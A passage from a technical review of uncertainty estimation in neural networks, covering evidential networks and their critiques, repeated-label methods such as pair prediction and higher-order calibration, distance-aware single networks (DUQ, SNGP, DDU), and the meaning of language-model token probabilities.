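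Later methods replaced the squared error with the expected negative log-likelihood. Shen and colleagues prove that two of these, belief matching and posterior networks, have the same objective as the later version of prior networks when that version is trained without unfamiliar inputs, although their inventors justified them quite differently.

Evidential regression, introduced by Amini and colleagues, applies the idea to quantities. The network outputs four numbers: a predicted mean γ and three positive numbers v, α and β, with α above 1. They describe a distribution over possible Gaussians, from which the method calculates

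- data uncertainty: β / (α − 1)
- model uncertainty: β / (v(α − 1))

The main part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed value, averaged over those Gaussians. This part can't determine how to split the uncertainty between the data and the model. With α = 2, setting v = 1 and β = 1 gives a data uncertainty of 1 and a model uncertainty of 1, while setting v = 4 and β = 1.6 gives 1.6 and 0.4. Both settings predict the same distribution for the observed value, so they have the same likelihood on any data. An added penalty, |y − γ| × (2v + α), determines the split instead. It is smaller for smaller v, so it favours attributing the uncertainty to the model, whatever its true source.

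### Why minimising the loss is not enough

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the problem is general. A network can learn probabilities from labels because the labels occur with certain frequencies. It can't learn a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over those probabilities, in the same way, because the true probability for an input is one fixed number and the data contain no sample of probabilities to match. Model uncertainty describes the state of the learner, and there is no correct value to compare it with.

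Bengs and colleagues therefore set two minimal requirements. The reported uncertainty should fall, on average, as the number of examples grows. With unlimited data it should vanish, leaving all the probability on the true value.

Without a penalty, the loss cannot teach the network to report its own ignorance. Suppose the network predicts a fair coin by outputting the two parameters of a beta distribution over the probability of heads. With parameters of (1, 1), the expected squared error is 0.667 whichever side lands up. With (100, 100) it is 0.502, because a narrower distribution adds less variance to the error. Increasing both parameters equally always lowers the loss further, whether the network has seen ten tosses or ten million. The same happens with the negative log-likelihood, since both losses are convex.

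Adding the penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit, but then λ determines where they stop. For the expected negative log-likelihood, Shen and colleagues derived the best parameter for a class with true probability p:

parameter = 1 + p / λ

The table applies this formula to a fair coin, whose true entropy is 0.693.

| λ | Best parameters | Standard deviation of the probability | Estimated data uncertainty (average entropy) |
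|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 0.139 | 0.653 |
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.049 | 0.688 |
| 0.001 | (501, 501) | 0.016 | 0.693 |

The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so more data can't reduce the reported model uncertainty once the network has reached the best parameters. The estimated data uncertainty also varies with λ, although the coin stays the same. In the hidden-groups world, half of the labels are also 1, so a network that couldn't tell the groups apart would have the same best parameters, and its extra output wouldn't distinguish the two worlds.

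Some of the original evidence against these methods was weaker. Shen and colleagues say that the proofs by Bengs and colleagues wrongly treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero, when it is minus infinity. With the right value, any positive penalty of this kind rules out complete certainty. Even so, the formula above leads to much the same objection to the methods.

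The simulation by Bengs and colleagues is also less damaging than it looks. With a penalty weight of λ = 10 and 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, the best distribution had an entropy of 4.87 bits on a grid of 1,000 values, where zero would mean certainty. But a bell-shaped distribution with that entropy has a standard deviation of only about 0.007. The entropy also fell steadily as the tosses increased, and was usually almost the same whenever the number of tosses divided by λ was the same, as one would expect if the penalty counted once for the whole data set. In the losses that train networks, the penalty counts once per example, so its influence doesn't shrink as data are added.

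### Tests with more data

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training several kinds of evidential network on real data sets of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. The estimated data uncertainty changed with λ, as the formula implies.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential outputs with a reference distribution and, according to Shen and colleagues, found them inconsistent with it. Shen and colleagues then developed a practical approximation to such a reference. They trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one more network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of the other networks' predictions. The final network's model uncertainty fell as the data increased.

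This final network needs only one forward pass per prediction. It was among the best methods tested at detecting out-of-distribution images and at identifying wrong answers, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. But the developer has to train the other networks first, so the method saves computation only at prediction time. The information about model uncertainty comes from the differences between those networks, and a single training run on single labels doesn't provide that information.

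### Useful rankings

The strongest argument for evidential networks is their performance in practice. Jürgens and colleagues note that many authors claim leading results in out-of-distribution detection, robustness to deliberately altered inputs, and active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. Detection only requires ranking the inputs, so the parameter sum can be a good detector even if it doesn't measure what the network knows.

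Shen and colleagues accept this use and recommend the methods as efficient detectors. They note that the logarithm of the parameter sum is the negative free energy of the logits, so the training closely resembles an existing method that trains a network to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs by energy. On CIFAR-10, detection of four unfamiliar datasets improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. A smaller λ lowers the network's reported ignorance about every familiar input, regardless of the amount of data, so the setting that ranked inputs best also understated ignorance the most.

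Active learning is more demanding, because labelling an ambiguous image repeatedly teaches the network little. Ranking images by a score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can waste the labelling budget on ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that this problem often goes unnoticed on standard benchmarks because they contain few ambiguous examples.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites all three critiques and studies further forms of regularisation for evidential networks. However, changing the regularisation penalty can't supply information that single labels lack.

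### A second label for the same input

We could tell the two worlds apart by having two doctors label every scan independently. Their labels would always match in the hidden-groups world, but only by chance in the coin world.

| Labels for one scan | Coin world | Hidden-groups world |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The share of scans with two labels of 1 is the average of p², where p is a scan's true probability. The ordinary formula for a variance then gives

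variance of p within the group = chance that both labels are 1 − (chance that one label is 1)²

The variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the coin world and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the hidden-groups world. The method also works for cases in between. If half the scans have a true probability of 0.8 and half have 0.2, both labels are 1 for 34% of scans, so the variance is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. The true probabilities therefore differ from the network's 0.5 by 0.3.

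Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. A network receives an input and predicts a pair of labels, using ordinary cross-entropy over all possible pairs. The developer then compares the probability of a label with its probability given that the other label is the same. Johnson and colleagues liken this to letting a student look at someone else's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't know the subject. For a label y, the variance is

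P(first = y) × [P(second = y, given first = y) − P(first = y)]

In the hidden-groups world, this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The pairs are needed only for training. For a new input, the network predicts both probabilities itself.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the predictions for pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability. The result holds however the true probabilities vary from input to input, but the two labels in each pair must be drawn independently for the same input. It also gives intervals for the true probability. For example, if a network predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of such inputs have a true probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

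Real networks are not perfectly calibrated over pairs. For two classes, Johnson and colleagues also show how to correct the variance with held-out pairs. The corrected intervals are wider, but they remain valid even for a badly calibrated network.

### Does pair prediction work on photographs?

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has enough human labels per image to estimate the true probabilities. They first trained the networks on images with three labels each, then used half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images for further training and validation, and tested on the other half. They gave the competing methods the same pairs of labels as separate examples.

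The table compares each method's predicted variance with the actual squared gap between its probabilities and the annotators' answers, summed over the ten classes. In the harder version, the team added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

| Method | Accuracy | Predicted variance | Actual squared gap | Harder version: predicted | Harder version: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 94.9% | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
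| Evidential network | 88.5% | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 93.6% | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 94.9% | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design whose output layer responds to how far an input is from the training data. Without paired labels, it predicted a variance of 0.005, while the actual gap was 0.052, so the design alone does not explain the good result.

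The ensemble predicted the same variance in both versions, although its actual gap almost tripled. Its networks made similar errors, as in the hidden-groups world. The evidential network did worst, partly because its ordinary probabilities were poorly calibrated. The test therefore shows that a badly fitted evidential network failed to detect its own errors, and a better-tuned one might have a smaller gap.

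The pair networks sometimes overfitted the small data set and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the team added a small penalty to discourage them.

### Many ways to say the same thing

Repeated labels also help when there are many correct answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". A correct reply could name the digit, spell it or say whether it was even, so a network that had learned the digit would still give any particular reply a low probability.

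The network had not learned digit 2,506. It assigned the reply "Sure, that's six" a probability of about 0.008. When it was given that reply as a first answer, it assigned a probability of about 0.032 to repeating it. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.25, a confidence score that corrects for the many ways to word an answer. The score for "That's an even number" was 0.53, which is reasonable because about half of all digits are even.

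For a calibrated network, the average share of replies that are false can't exceed one minus the average score. The measured shares were usually slightly below this limit. But some scores were above 1, which a calibrated network can't produce, and a few exceeded 10,000. These extreme scores tended to occur when the first reply was malformed. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest filtering replies by how far the score is above or below 1. This filter let through no more false replies than the usual alternatives, and often fewer.

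In another test, a network learned to imitate experts who crossed a frozen lake while avoiding an unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the network could see it only half the time. Copying the experts' average behaviour would sometimes lead the network across the patch. After training on paired demonstrations, the network gave risky paths lower scores whenever the patch was hidden, and the filter chose a route around the lake.

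### Matching the whole distribution

With two labels per input, we can estimate the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but not their full distribution. Suppose half the inputs in one group have a true probability of 0.2 and half have 0.8. In another group, 18% have a probability of 0, 18% have 1 and the remaining 64% have 0.5. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both. But the average entropy, which measures data uncertainty, is 0.50 in the first group and 0.44 in the second.

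Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define higher-order calibration. A network that outputs a second-order distribution has this property if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the true probabilities follow it. The average entropy under that distribution then equals the average true data uncertainty of those inputs, and the mutual information measures how much their true probabilities differ.

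Checking this directly would require the true probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues use several independent labels per input. With two classes and k labels, a developer can recover the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, where p is the true probability of one class. Two labels are enough if data uncertainty is measured by 4p(1 − p), which depends only on p and p², but entropy requires more. The remaining error in the full distribution of p shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

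The simplest way to achieve this property leaves the network unchanged. The developer groups held-out inputs by the network's ordinary predictions and records the proportions of each label for every input in a group. The collection of these proportions becomes the second-order output for later inputs in the same group. In the hidden-groups world, the collection would contain only "all 1" and "all 0", in equal numbers.

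Ahdritz and colleagues applied this to a ResNet trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with one label each. They used half of CIFAR-10H to build the second-order outputs and tested on the other half. They formed 100 groups, one for each combination of predicted class and tenth of the confidence range. The estimates of data uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped.

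The images with the highest share of model uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight close-ups, which people recognised easily. Those with the highest share of data uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, although annotators also disagreed about a few that looked clear. This distinction would help a developer choose between better training and better cameras.

The method can require a lot of data. With ten classes, two labels per example can produce 55 different sets of proportions, but ten labels can produce 92,378, and each group needs enough examples to estimate how common each set is. The guarantee also holds only on average over a group, so it can't show which scan in the hidden-groups world belongs to a patient who needs a cast. Some outcomes also can't be repeated, such as whether a patient recovers from an operation.

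### Disputes about the division itself

These methods define model uncertainty differently. Shen and colleagues require it to vanish as the data grow. Johnson and colleagues define it as the gap between the prediction and the truth, even if more data would never close that gap. Suppose a network is too simple to separate the hidden groups. After a million more scans with single labels, networks trained on different subsets would all output 0.5, so measuring their disagreement would show no model uncertainty. Pair prediction would still give a variance of 0.25, the largest possible.

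Both answers are correct under their own definitions, but they imply different actions. The lack of disagreement means that more scans of the same kind won't help, while the large variance means that a better network might. The objections from Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) and Young (2026), described earlier, involve the same conflict. Bengs and colleagues add that giving a learner more functions to choose from increases its model uncertainty even if the data stay the same. A number labelled "model uncertainty" therefore means little unless its user knows which learner and which kind of new information it refers to.

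The other half of the division is also unsettled, because disagreement between annotators isn't always noise in the world. Two doctors with the same misconception will agree on a wrong diagnosis, so their paired labels will make the case look certain. If one doctor reads the other's report first, their labels will match more often than independent ones would, making the coin world look more like the hidden-groups world.

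Artificially generated ambiguity has problems too. Ambiguous-MNIST, which Mukhoti and colleagues created, contains blends of two digits with labels drawn from the probabilities of an existing network. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six human judgements per image for a sample of these blends. The majority label changed for about 33% of the images, compared with about 3% for ordinary MNIST digits. A network that reproduces the original labels may therefore have learned to match another network's probabilities, which differ from human judgements of ambiguity.

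Repeated labels also don't solve the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. The guarantees for pairs and for higher-order calibration are averages over inputs like those that people have labelled, and Ahdritz and colleagues list detecting unfamiliar inputs as an open question. The five softmax networks disagreed in the gap between −2 and 2, which had no training data and so would have no pairs of labels either.

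## Can a network's internal features reveal an unfamiliar input?

Researchers can't collect repeated labels for inputs they haven't anticipated, but they may be able to tell from an input itself that it is new. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals may label a house number as an animal, but the photograph looks unlike any animal photograph. Several methods use a single deterministic network and measure the distance between a new input's features and those of the training data. They treat a large distance as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

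Comparing pixels would be less useful than comparing features, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Training gives such photographs similar features, but it can also give an unfamiliar input features close to theirs.

### When different inputs get the same features

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give an example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, which both usually lie within a few units of zero. Apart from a few wrong labels, the class depends only on whether x₁ is positive. The best classifier therefore ignores x₂ and may give the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) identical features.

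Whether this is a fault depends on what x₂ measures. The classifier should flag a value of 1,000 if x₂ is a medical test result, but it is right to ignore that value if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training loss is the same in both cases, so minimizing it does not require the network to keep x₂.

van Amersfoort and colleagues call this problem feature collapse: unfamiliar inputs end up with the features of familiar ones. This is the overlap to which Pearce and colleagues attributed an average loss of 7.4 points of AUROC.

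### Keeping different inputs apart

The usual remedy limits how much the network can change distances. For any two inputs x and x′, the distance between their features should satisfy

a × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ b × distance(x, x′)

The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart. The upper limit stops small changes in the input, such as sensor noise, from moving the features far. The upper limit alone wouldn't prevent collapse, because a network that gave every input the same features would satisfy it.

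Residual connections can limit how much a network shrinks or stretches the distance between two inputs. A residual block adds the result of its calculation, g(x), to its input x. If g multiplies distances by at most c, where c is below 1, then adding g(x) changes the distance between two inputs by at most a share c of that distance. The block therefore multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

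Spectral normalisation controls c. During training, it estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector and scales the weights down if this factor exceeds a chosen limit.

The resulting guarantee can be very weak. With c = 0.9, one block scales distances by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9. Over three blocks, the range is 0.001 to 6.9 (0.1³ to 1.9³), so two inputs 1 apart could end up only 0.001 apart. Over the 16 blocks of a 50-layer ResNet, the lower limit would be 10⁻¹⁶.

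Developers often choose settings that guarantee even less. Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit for each layer to 3 in their tests on handwritten digits, and *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) used 6.0 for one of the methods described below. When c is 1 or more, 1 − c is zero or negative, so the formula allows complete collapse. The trained layers may stretch distances less than the limit permits, but only experiments can show whether the features stay apart.

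Mukhoti and colleagues also changed the ResNet. When an ordinary ResNet shrinks an image, its shortcut uses only one value from each 2 × 2 patch. They averaged all four values instead, so that a change to any of them reaches the next layer.

### Three ways to measure familiarity

DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces softmax with distances to class centres. For each class, the network multiplies the features by a matrix and compares the result with the centre of that class:

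score = exp(−mean squared distance / (2σ²))

The mean is over the coordinates, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, typical distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per coordinate give scores of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and if that score is low, uncertainty is high. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to add up to one, so they can all be close to zero.

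Training pushes the correct class's score towards 1 and the others towards 0. Each centre is a moving average of its class's transformed features. To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss when the sum of the scores responds too weakly or too strongly to input changes. Penalising only strong responses did not work. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this speculative, because the penalty controls only one direction of change at each input and the features could still collapse in others. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both distance limits into the architecture instead of using a penalty.

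SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), combines spectral normalisation with a new last layer that approximates a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose predictions have a larger variance further from the training data.

The new layer multiplies the features by fixed random weights, adds fixed offsets and takes cosines. Trainable weights then turn the cosines into logits, as in an ordinary last layer. A matrix keeps track of which combinations of cosines the training data produced. In a simplified form, the variance of a logit is

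variance = φᵀ (I + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ φ

where φ is the list of cosines for the new input, φᵢ is the list for training example i and I is the identity matrix. Suppose 99 training examples all have the same φᵢ, with length 1. A new input with the same cosines has a variance of 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01, while one whose cosines point at right angles to them, also with length 1, has a variance of 1.

The network can draw many sets of logits with this variance and average their softmax probabilities. A high variance generally makes the average less confident. The repeated draws involve only the last layer, so the input passes through the rest of the network only once. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) stresses that the aim is a simple layer that responds to distance, not an accurate Gaussian process.

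DDU, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the softmax layer. The developer trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and cross-entropy, then runs the training data through it once more to calculate the mean and covariance of each class's features. These define a Gaussian for each class. The density of a new input's features is the average of these Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is.

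A Gaussian accounts for features varying more in some directions than in others. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 2 along one feature and 0.5 along another. A point 2 units from the centre along the first feature has 61% of the peak density, while a point 2 units from the centre along the second has only 0.03%.

DDU treats inputs with a low density as unfamiliar and uses softmax entropy only to measure data uncertainty in the rest. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the density and softmax outputs separate because the Gaussians that best describe the features generally don't give the best class probabilities. A developer can also apply temperature scaling to the softmax layer without changing the density.

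DUQ's score doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An ambiguous digit halfway between two centres is some distance from both, so it may score as low as a picture of a shirt. SNGP could in principle separate the two kinds by comparing its draws, but Mukhoti and colleagues note that this would require the covariance between classes, which SNGP doesn't model.

### Tests against softmax and ensembles

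Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on a 28-layer Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy and AUROC for three kinds of unfamiliar image, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
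| SNGP | 96.0% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 96.0% | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble of five (entropy) | 96.6% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU was the best single network and about as good as the ensemble. DUQ was worse than plain softmax on all three collections, although it had done better than softmax in its original tests with an 18-layer ResNet. In the original test on house numbers, DUQ had an AUROC of 92.7%, against 90.6% for softmax and 93.3% for an ensemble of five. Its advantage over softmax was larger when a network trained on pictures of clothing had to detect handwritten digits, where DUQ had an AUROC of 95.5%, against 84.3% for softmax and 86.1% for the ensemble.

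DUQ is also hard to train with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to work on CIFAR-100. Neither could Postels, Segu and colleagues, whose *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes the failure to centres that become noisy when each class has few examples. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the gradient penalty. With spectral normalisation in place of the penalty and careful tuning, DUQ reached 88.7% on house numbers in that study, close to DDU's 89.6%, but its results varied much more than DDU's.

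ImageNet-O images, which were selected to fool ImageNet classifiers, were much harder to recognize as unfamiliar. With a 50-layer ResNet, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an AUROC of 50.7% for softmax entropy, 59.4% for DDU and 55.5% for the disagreement among three networks. DDU did best, but it would still miss most of these images at any threshold that accepted nearly all familiar ones.

The methods differ more in training time than in prediction time. Postels and colleagues measured both for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The times in the last row are the softmax times multiplied by five.

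| Method | Training, ms per image | Prediction, ms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| Five softmax networks | 5.70 | 1.80 |

DUQ is a single network, but training it can take about as long as training five softmax networks. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' tests, one pass through the training data took 103 seconds for DUQ and 105 seconds for the five softmax networks.

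In newer tests by Hofman and colleagues, who trained 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, an ensemble was still clearly better than a single softmax network at detecting images far from the training data. Ensemble-based methods needed about 25 hours of training, compared with 3 for a single network. The single softmax network was hard to beat, however, when the task was to withhold doubtful predictions on familiar images.

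Results in active learning are more mixed. Mukhoti and colleagues tested several methods of selecting images to label from 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while a network using softmax entropy for selection never got much above 50%. Hofman and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has few ambiguous images. DUQ, which uses a single network, came close to the ensembles, but scores that combined both kinds of uncertainty worked at least as well as model uncertainty alone. This is consistent with the warning from Mukhoti and colleagues that benchmarks with few ambiguous images hide the harm of combining the two kinds of uncertainty.

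### An unfamiliar input is not always a wrong answer

A detector that flags house numbers as unfamiliar may still be bad at predicting mistakes on slightly altered photographs. Postels and colleagues tested this by distorting CIFAR images and street photographs at increasing strengths, and by lowering the sun and adding rain in the driving simulator CARLA. For the street scenes, the networks had to label every pixel.

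They call their results calibration, but they measured ranking, because distances and densities are not probabilities. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a correct one.

| Method | Distorted CIFAR-10 | Distorted CIFAR-100 | Distorted street photographs | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
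| DUQ | 77.3% | – | – | – |
| DDU density | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |

DDU's density was much worse than softmax entropy everywhere, and in the simulator it was worse than guessing. SNGP did very slightly worse than softmax in the simulator, although Postels and colleagues say it consistently beat softmax.

Their explanation is that features contain information unrelated to whether the answer is right. For example, a car in fog may be easy to recognise even if its features are unusual, while a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 may have familiar features and be impossible to classify. SNGP avoids part of this problem because its uncertainty comes from the predicted probabilities.

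The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, which uses density only to detect unfamiliar inputs and measures ambiguity with softmax entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues also used distorted CIFAR-10 images, but they tested whether density could be used to distinguish them from undistorted ones, and DDU did better at this than the other single networks. If a network still classifies a blurred photograph correctly, high uncertainty counts as a success in the test by Mukhoti and colleagues but as a failure in the one by Postels and colleagues.

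The two teams' results also conflict on the same task. Using a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.8% for DDU on house numbers, while Postels and colleagues measured 66.3%. The second team's networks were less accurate (88.4% against 94.9%), so weaker training may explain some of the gap. But SNGP did about equally well in both studies (93.2% and 92.5%), so density scores may depend more on the details of training than SNGP does.

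Even so, the simulator results are a strong reason not to rely on density alone to predict when a network is likely to be wrong.

### How much does the distance limit contribute?

Mukhoti and colleagues trained the Wide-ResNet with and without spectral normalisation, so readers can separate the normalisation's effect from that of the density score. Both versions had residual connections.

| Training data and unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy, no normalisation | Density, no normalisation | Density with normalisation |
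|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 77.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 78.1% | 83.1% |

In three of the five tests, most or all of the improvement over softmax came from using density. When the CIFAR-10 network was tested on house numbers, density and normalisation contributed about equally. In the last test, density did worse than softmax without normalisation and better with it. Normalisation also raised softmax entropy's score in that test to 82.6%, so density was only slightly ahead when both used normalisation.

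DUQ's gradient penalty had similarly uneven effects. It raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 86.1% to 92.7% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%. When a network trained on clothing was used to detect digits, the best penalty improved the AUROC by only 0.7 points, and stronger penalties lowered it below its value with no penalty.

Postels and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with constraints of varying strength and tested them on rotated digits. Stronger distance limits brought no clear benefit, although they should generally improve the uncertainty, at least up to a point, if these methods work mainly by preventing collapse. For DUQ, a stronger penalty went with a worse ranking of errors (a correlation of −0.83). MIR, the only method that clearly improved with a stronger constraint, has no distance limit. It adds a second network that must reconstruct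 the input from the features, so the features have to keep information that classification alone would discard.

Postels and colleagues suspect that the problem is measuring the distance between images by their pixel values. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many of these values but not what the photograph shows. Replacing one small object may change the correct answer even though it changes few values. A network that preserves these distances therefore doesn't necessarily preserve the differences that matter.

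### Pretrained networks and earlier layers

Pretraining is another way to keep this information, and Pearce and colleagues' test with a pretrained network suggested that it helps. Postels and colleagues included a method of this kind, DCU, which has no distance limit. It first trains the network to match two altered copies of the same image and to distinguish them from copies of other images. This contrastive training encourages features that identify individual images. The network then learns the classes, and the developer fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, as in DDU.

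Trained on CIFAR-10, DCU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 99.2% and CIFAR-100 images with 92.1%, compared with 93.7% and 75.8% for an ensemble. Good detection therefore doesn't require a distance limit. Better features made unfamiliar images easier to detect, but they did not make density a reliable guide to mistakes. DCU ranked errors on distorted CIFAR-10 images hardly better than softmax entropy did (79.4% against 78.2%), and slightly worse on distorted CIFAR-100 images.

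Earlier layers may also retain features that the last layer has discarded. In the example with two measurements, an early layer might still respond to x₂ even if the last one doesn't. Jordahn and colleagues applied this idea to regression by attaching a variance head to every layer.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes an older detector that measures an input's distance to each class at several layers. A small regression model combines these distances. The developer has to train this model on examples of unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs, so the detector may work less well on other kinds of input.

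MACS works on existing networks without retraining them, and has been applied to VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. It compresses the input to each selected layer into a short list of numbers, groups similar lists into clusters, and records which classes usually occur in each cluster. For a new image, the clusters therefore give a separate estimate of the class probabilities at each selected layer. MACS compares this set of estimates with the typical set for the predicted class.

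Suppose a network labels an image "cat". Its middle layers usually point to "cat" when it makes this prediction. If they point to "truck" instead, the confidence score used by Capelli and colleagues falls, even if the softmax probability is 0.99. The researchers use this same score to detect wrong answers, unfamiliar images and deliberately altered images. They report better results than existing methods on both networks they tested, with much less computation.

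Because MACS compares the layers with the network's answer, it addresses one of the weaknesses that Postels and colleagues found in density scores. It can't add a distance limit to an already trained network, so the choice between the two approaches often depends on whether the developer can retrain the network. Reading earlier layers may also cause false alarms. These layers respond to lighting and texture as well as to objects, so a familiar object in unusual light may produce unfamiliar features.

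## Do a language model's token probabilities show what it knows?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a softmax probability. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network therefore gives each token in an answer a probability of coming next, but users usually want the probability that the answer is true.

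### Tokens, strings and meanings

A language model calculates each token's probability from the text before it, and the probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 45% of the time, "It is Paris" 35% of the time and "Lyon" 20% of the time. The string "Paris" has a probability of 45%, but the answer Paris has a probability of 45% + 35% = 80%, because the first two strings both give it.

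The probability of a single token can be even more misleading. In this example, "Paris" has two different probabilities, and neither matches the 0.80. It has a probability of 0.45 as the first token of the answer, and a probability of 1 after "It is", where the model always continues with "Paris".

Longer answers widen the gap. If a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.35, even if every other wording would have meant the same. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5, a leading language model at the time, was poorly calibrated when answering questions. Its calibration improved when the researchers phrased each candidate answer in several ways. The pair prediction method of Johnson and colleagues addresses the same problem by training on two answers to each question.

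A more direct solution is to add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning. Nobody can list every such string, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. The semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If the true share is 0.80, chance typically moves the estimate by about 0.06. The answers all come from a single network, but the method needs 50 of them instead of one.

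### An answer at the end of written reasoning

Many models write out a line of reasoning before they answer. The network then calculates the probability of the answer from the question and everything it has written since. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the lines of reasoning that the model might have written:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer, given that reasoning)

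Suppose a model's reasoning on a maths problem leads to 12 in 60% of attempts and to 15 in the other 40%. At the end of each attempt, the model gives the answer it reached a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. A user who sees one attempt that reached 12 sees a probability of 0.99 for 12, but the probability of 12 across all attempts is only 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60.

The 0.99 therefore measures how clearly the answer follows from the reasoning already written. The uncertainty arose earlier, at the token where the two attempts diverged. That token is hard to find. Many other tokens also have low probabilities, but only because the same step can be worded in several ways.

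### Multiple-choice questions before and after further training

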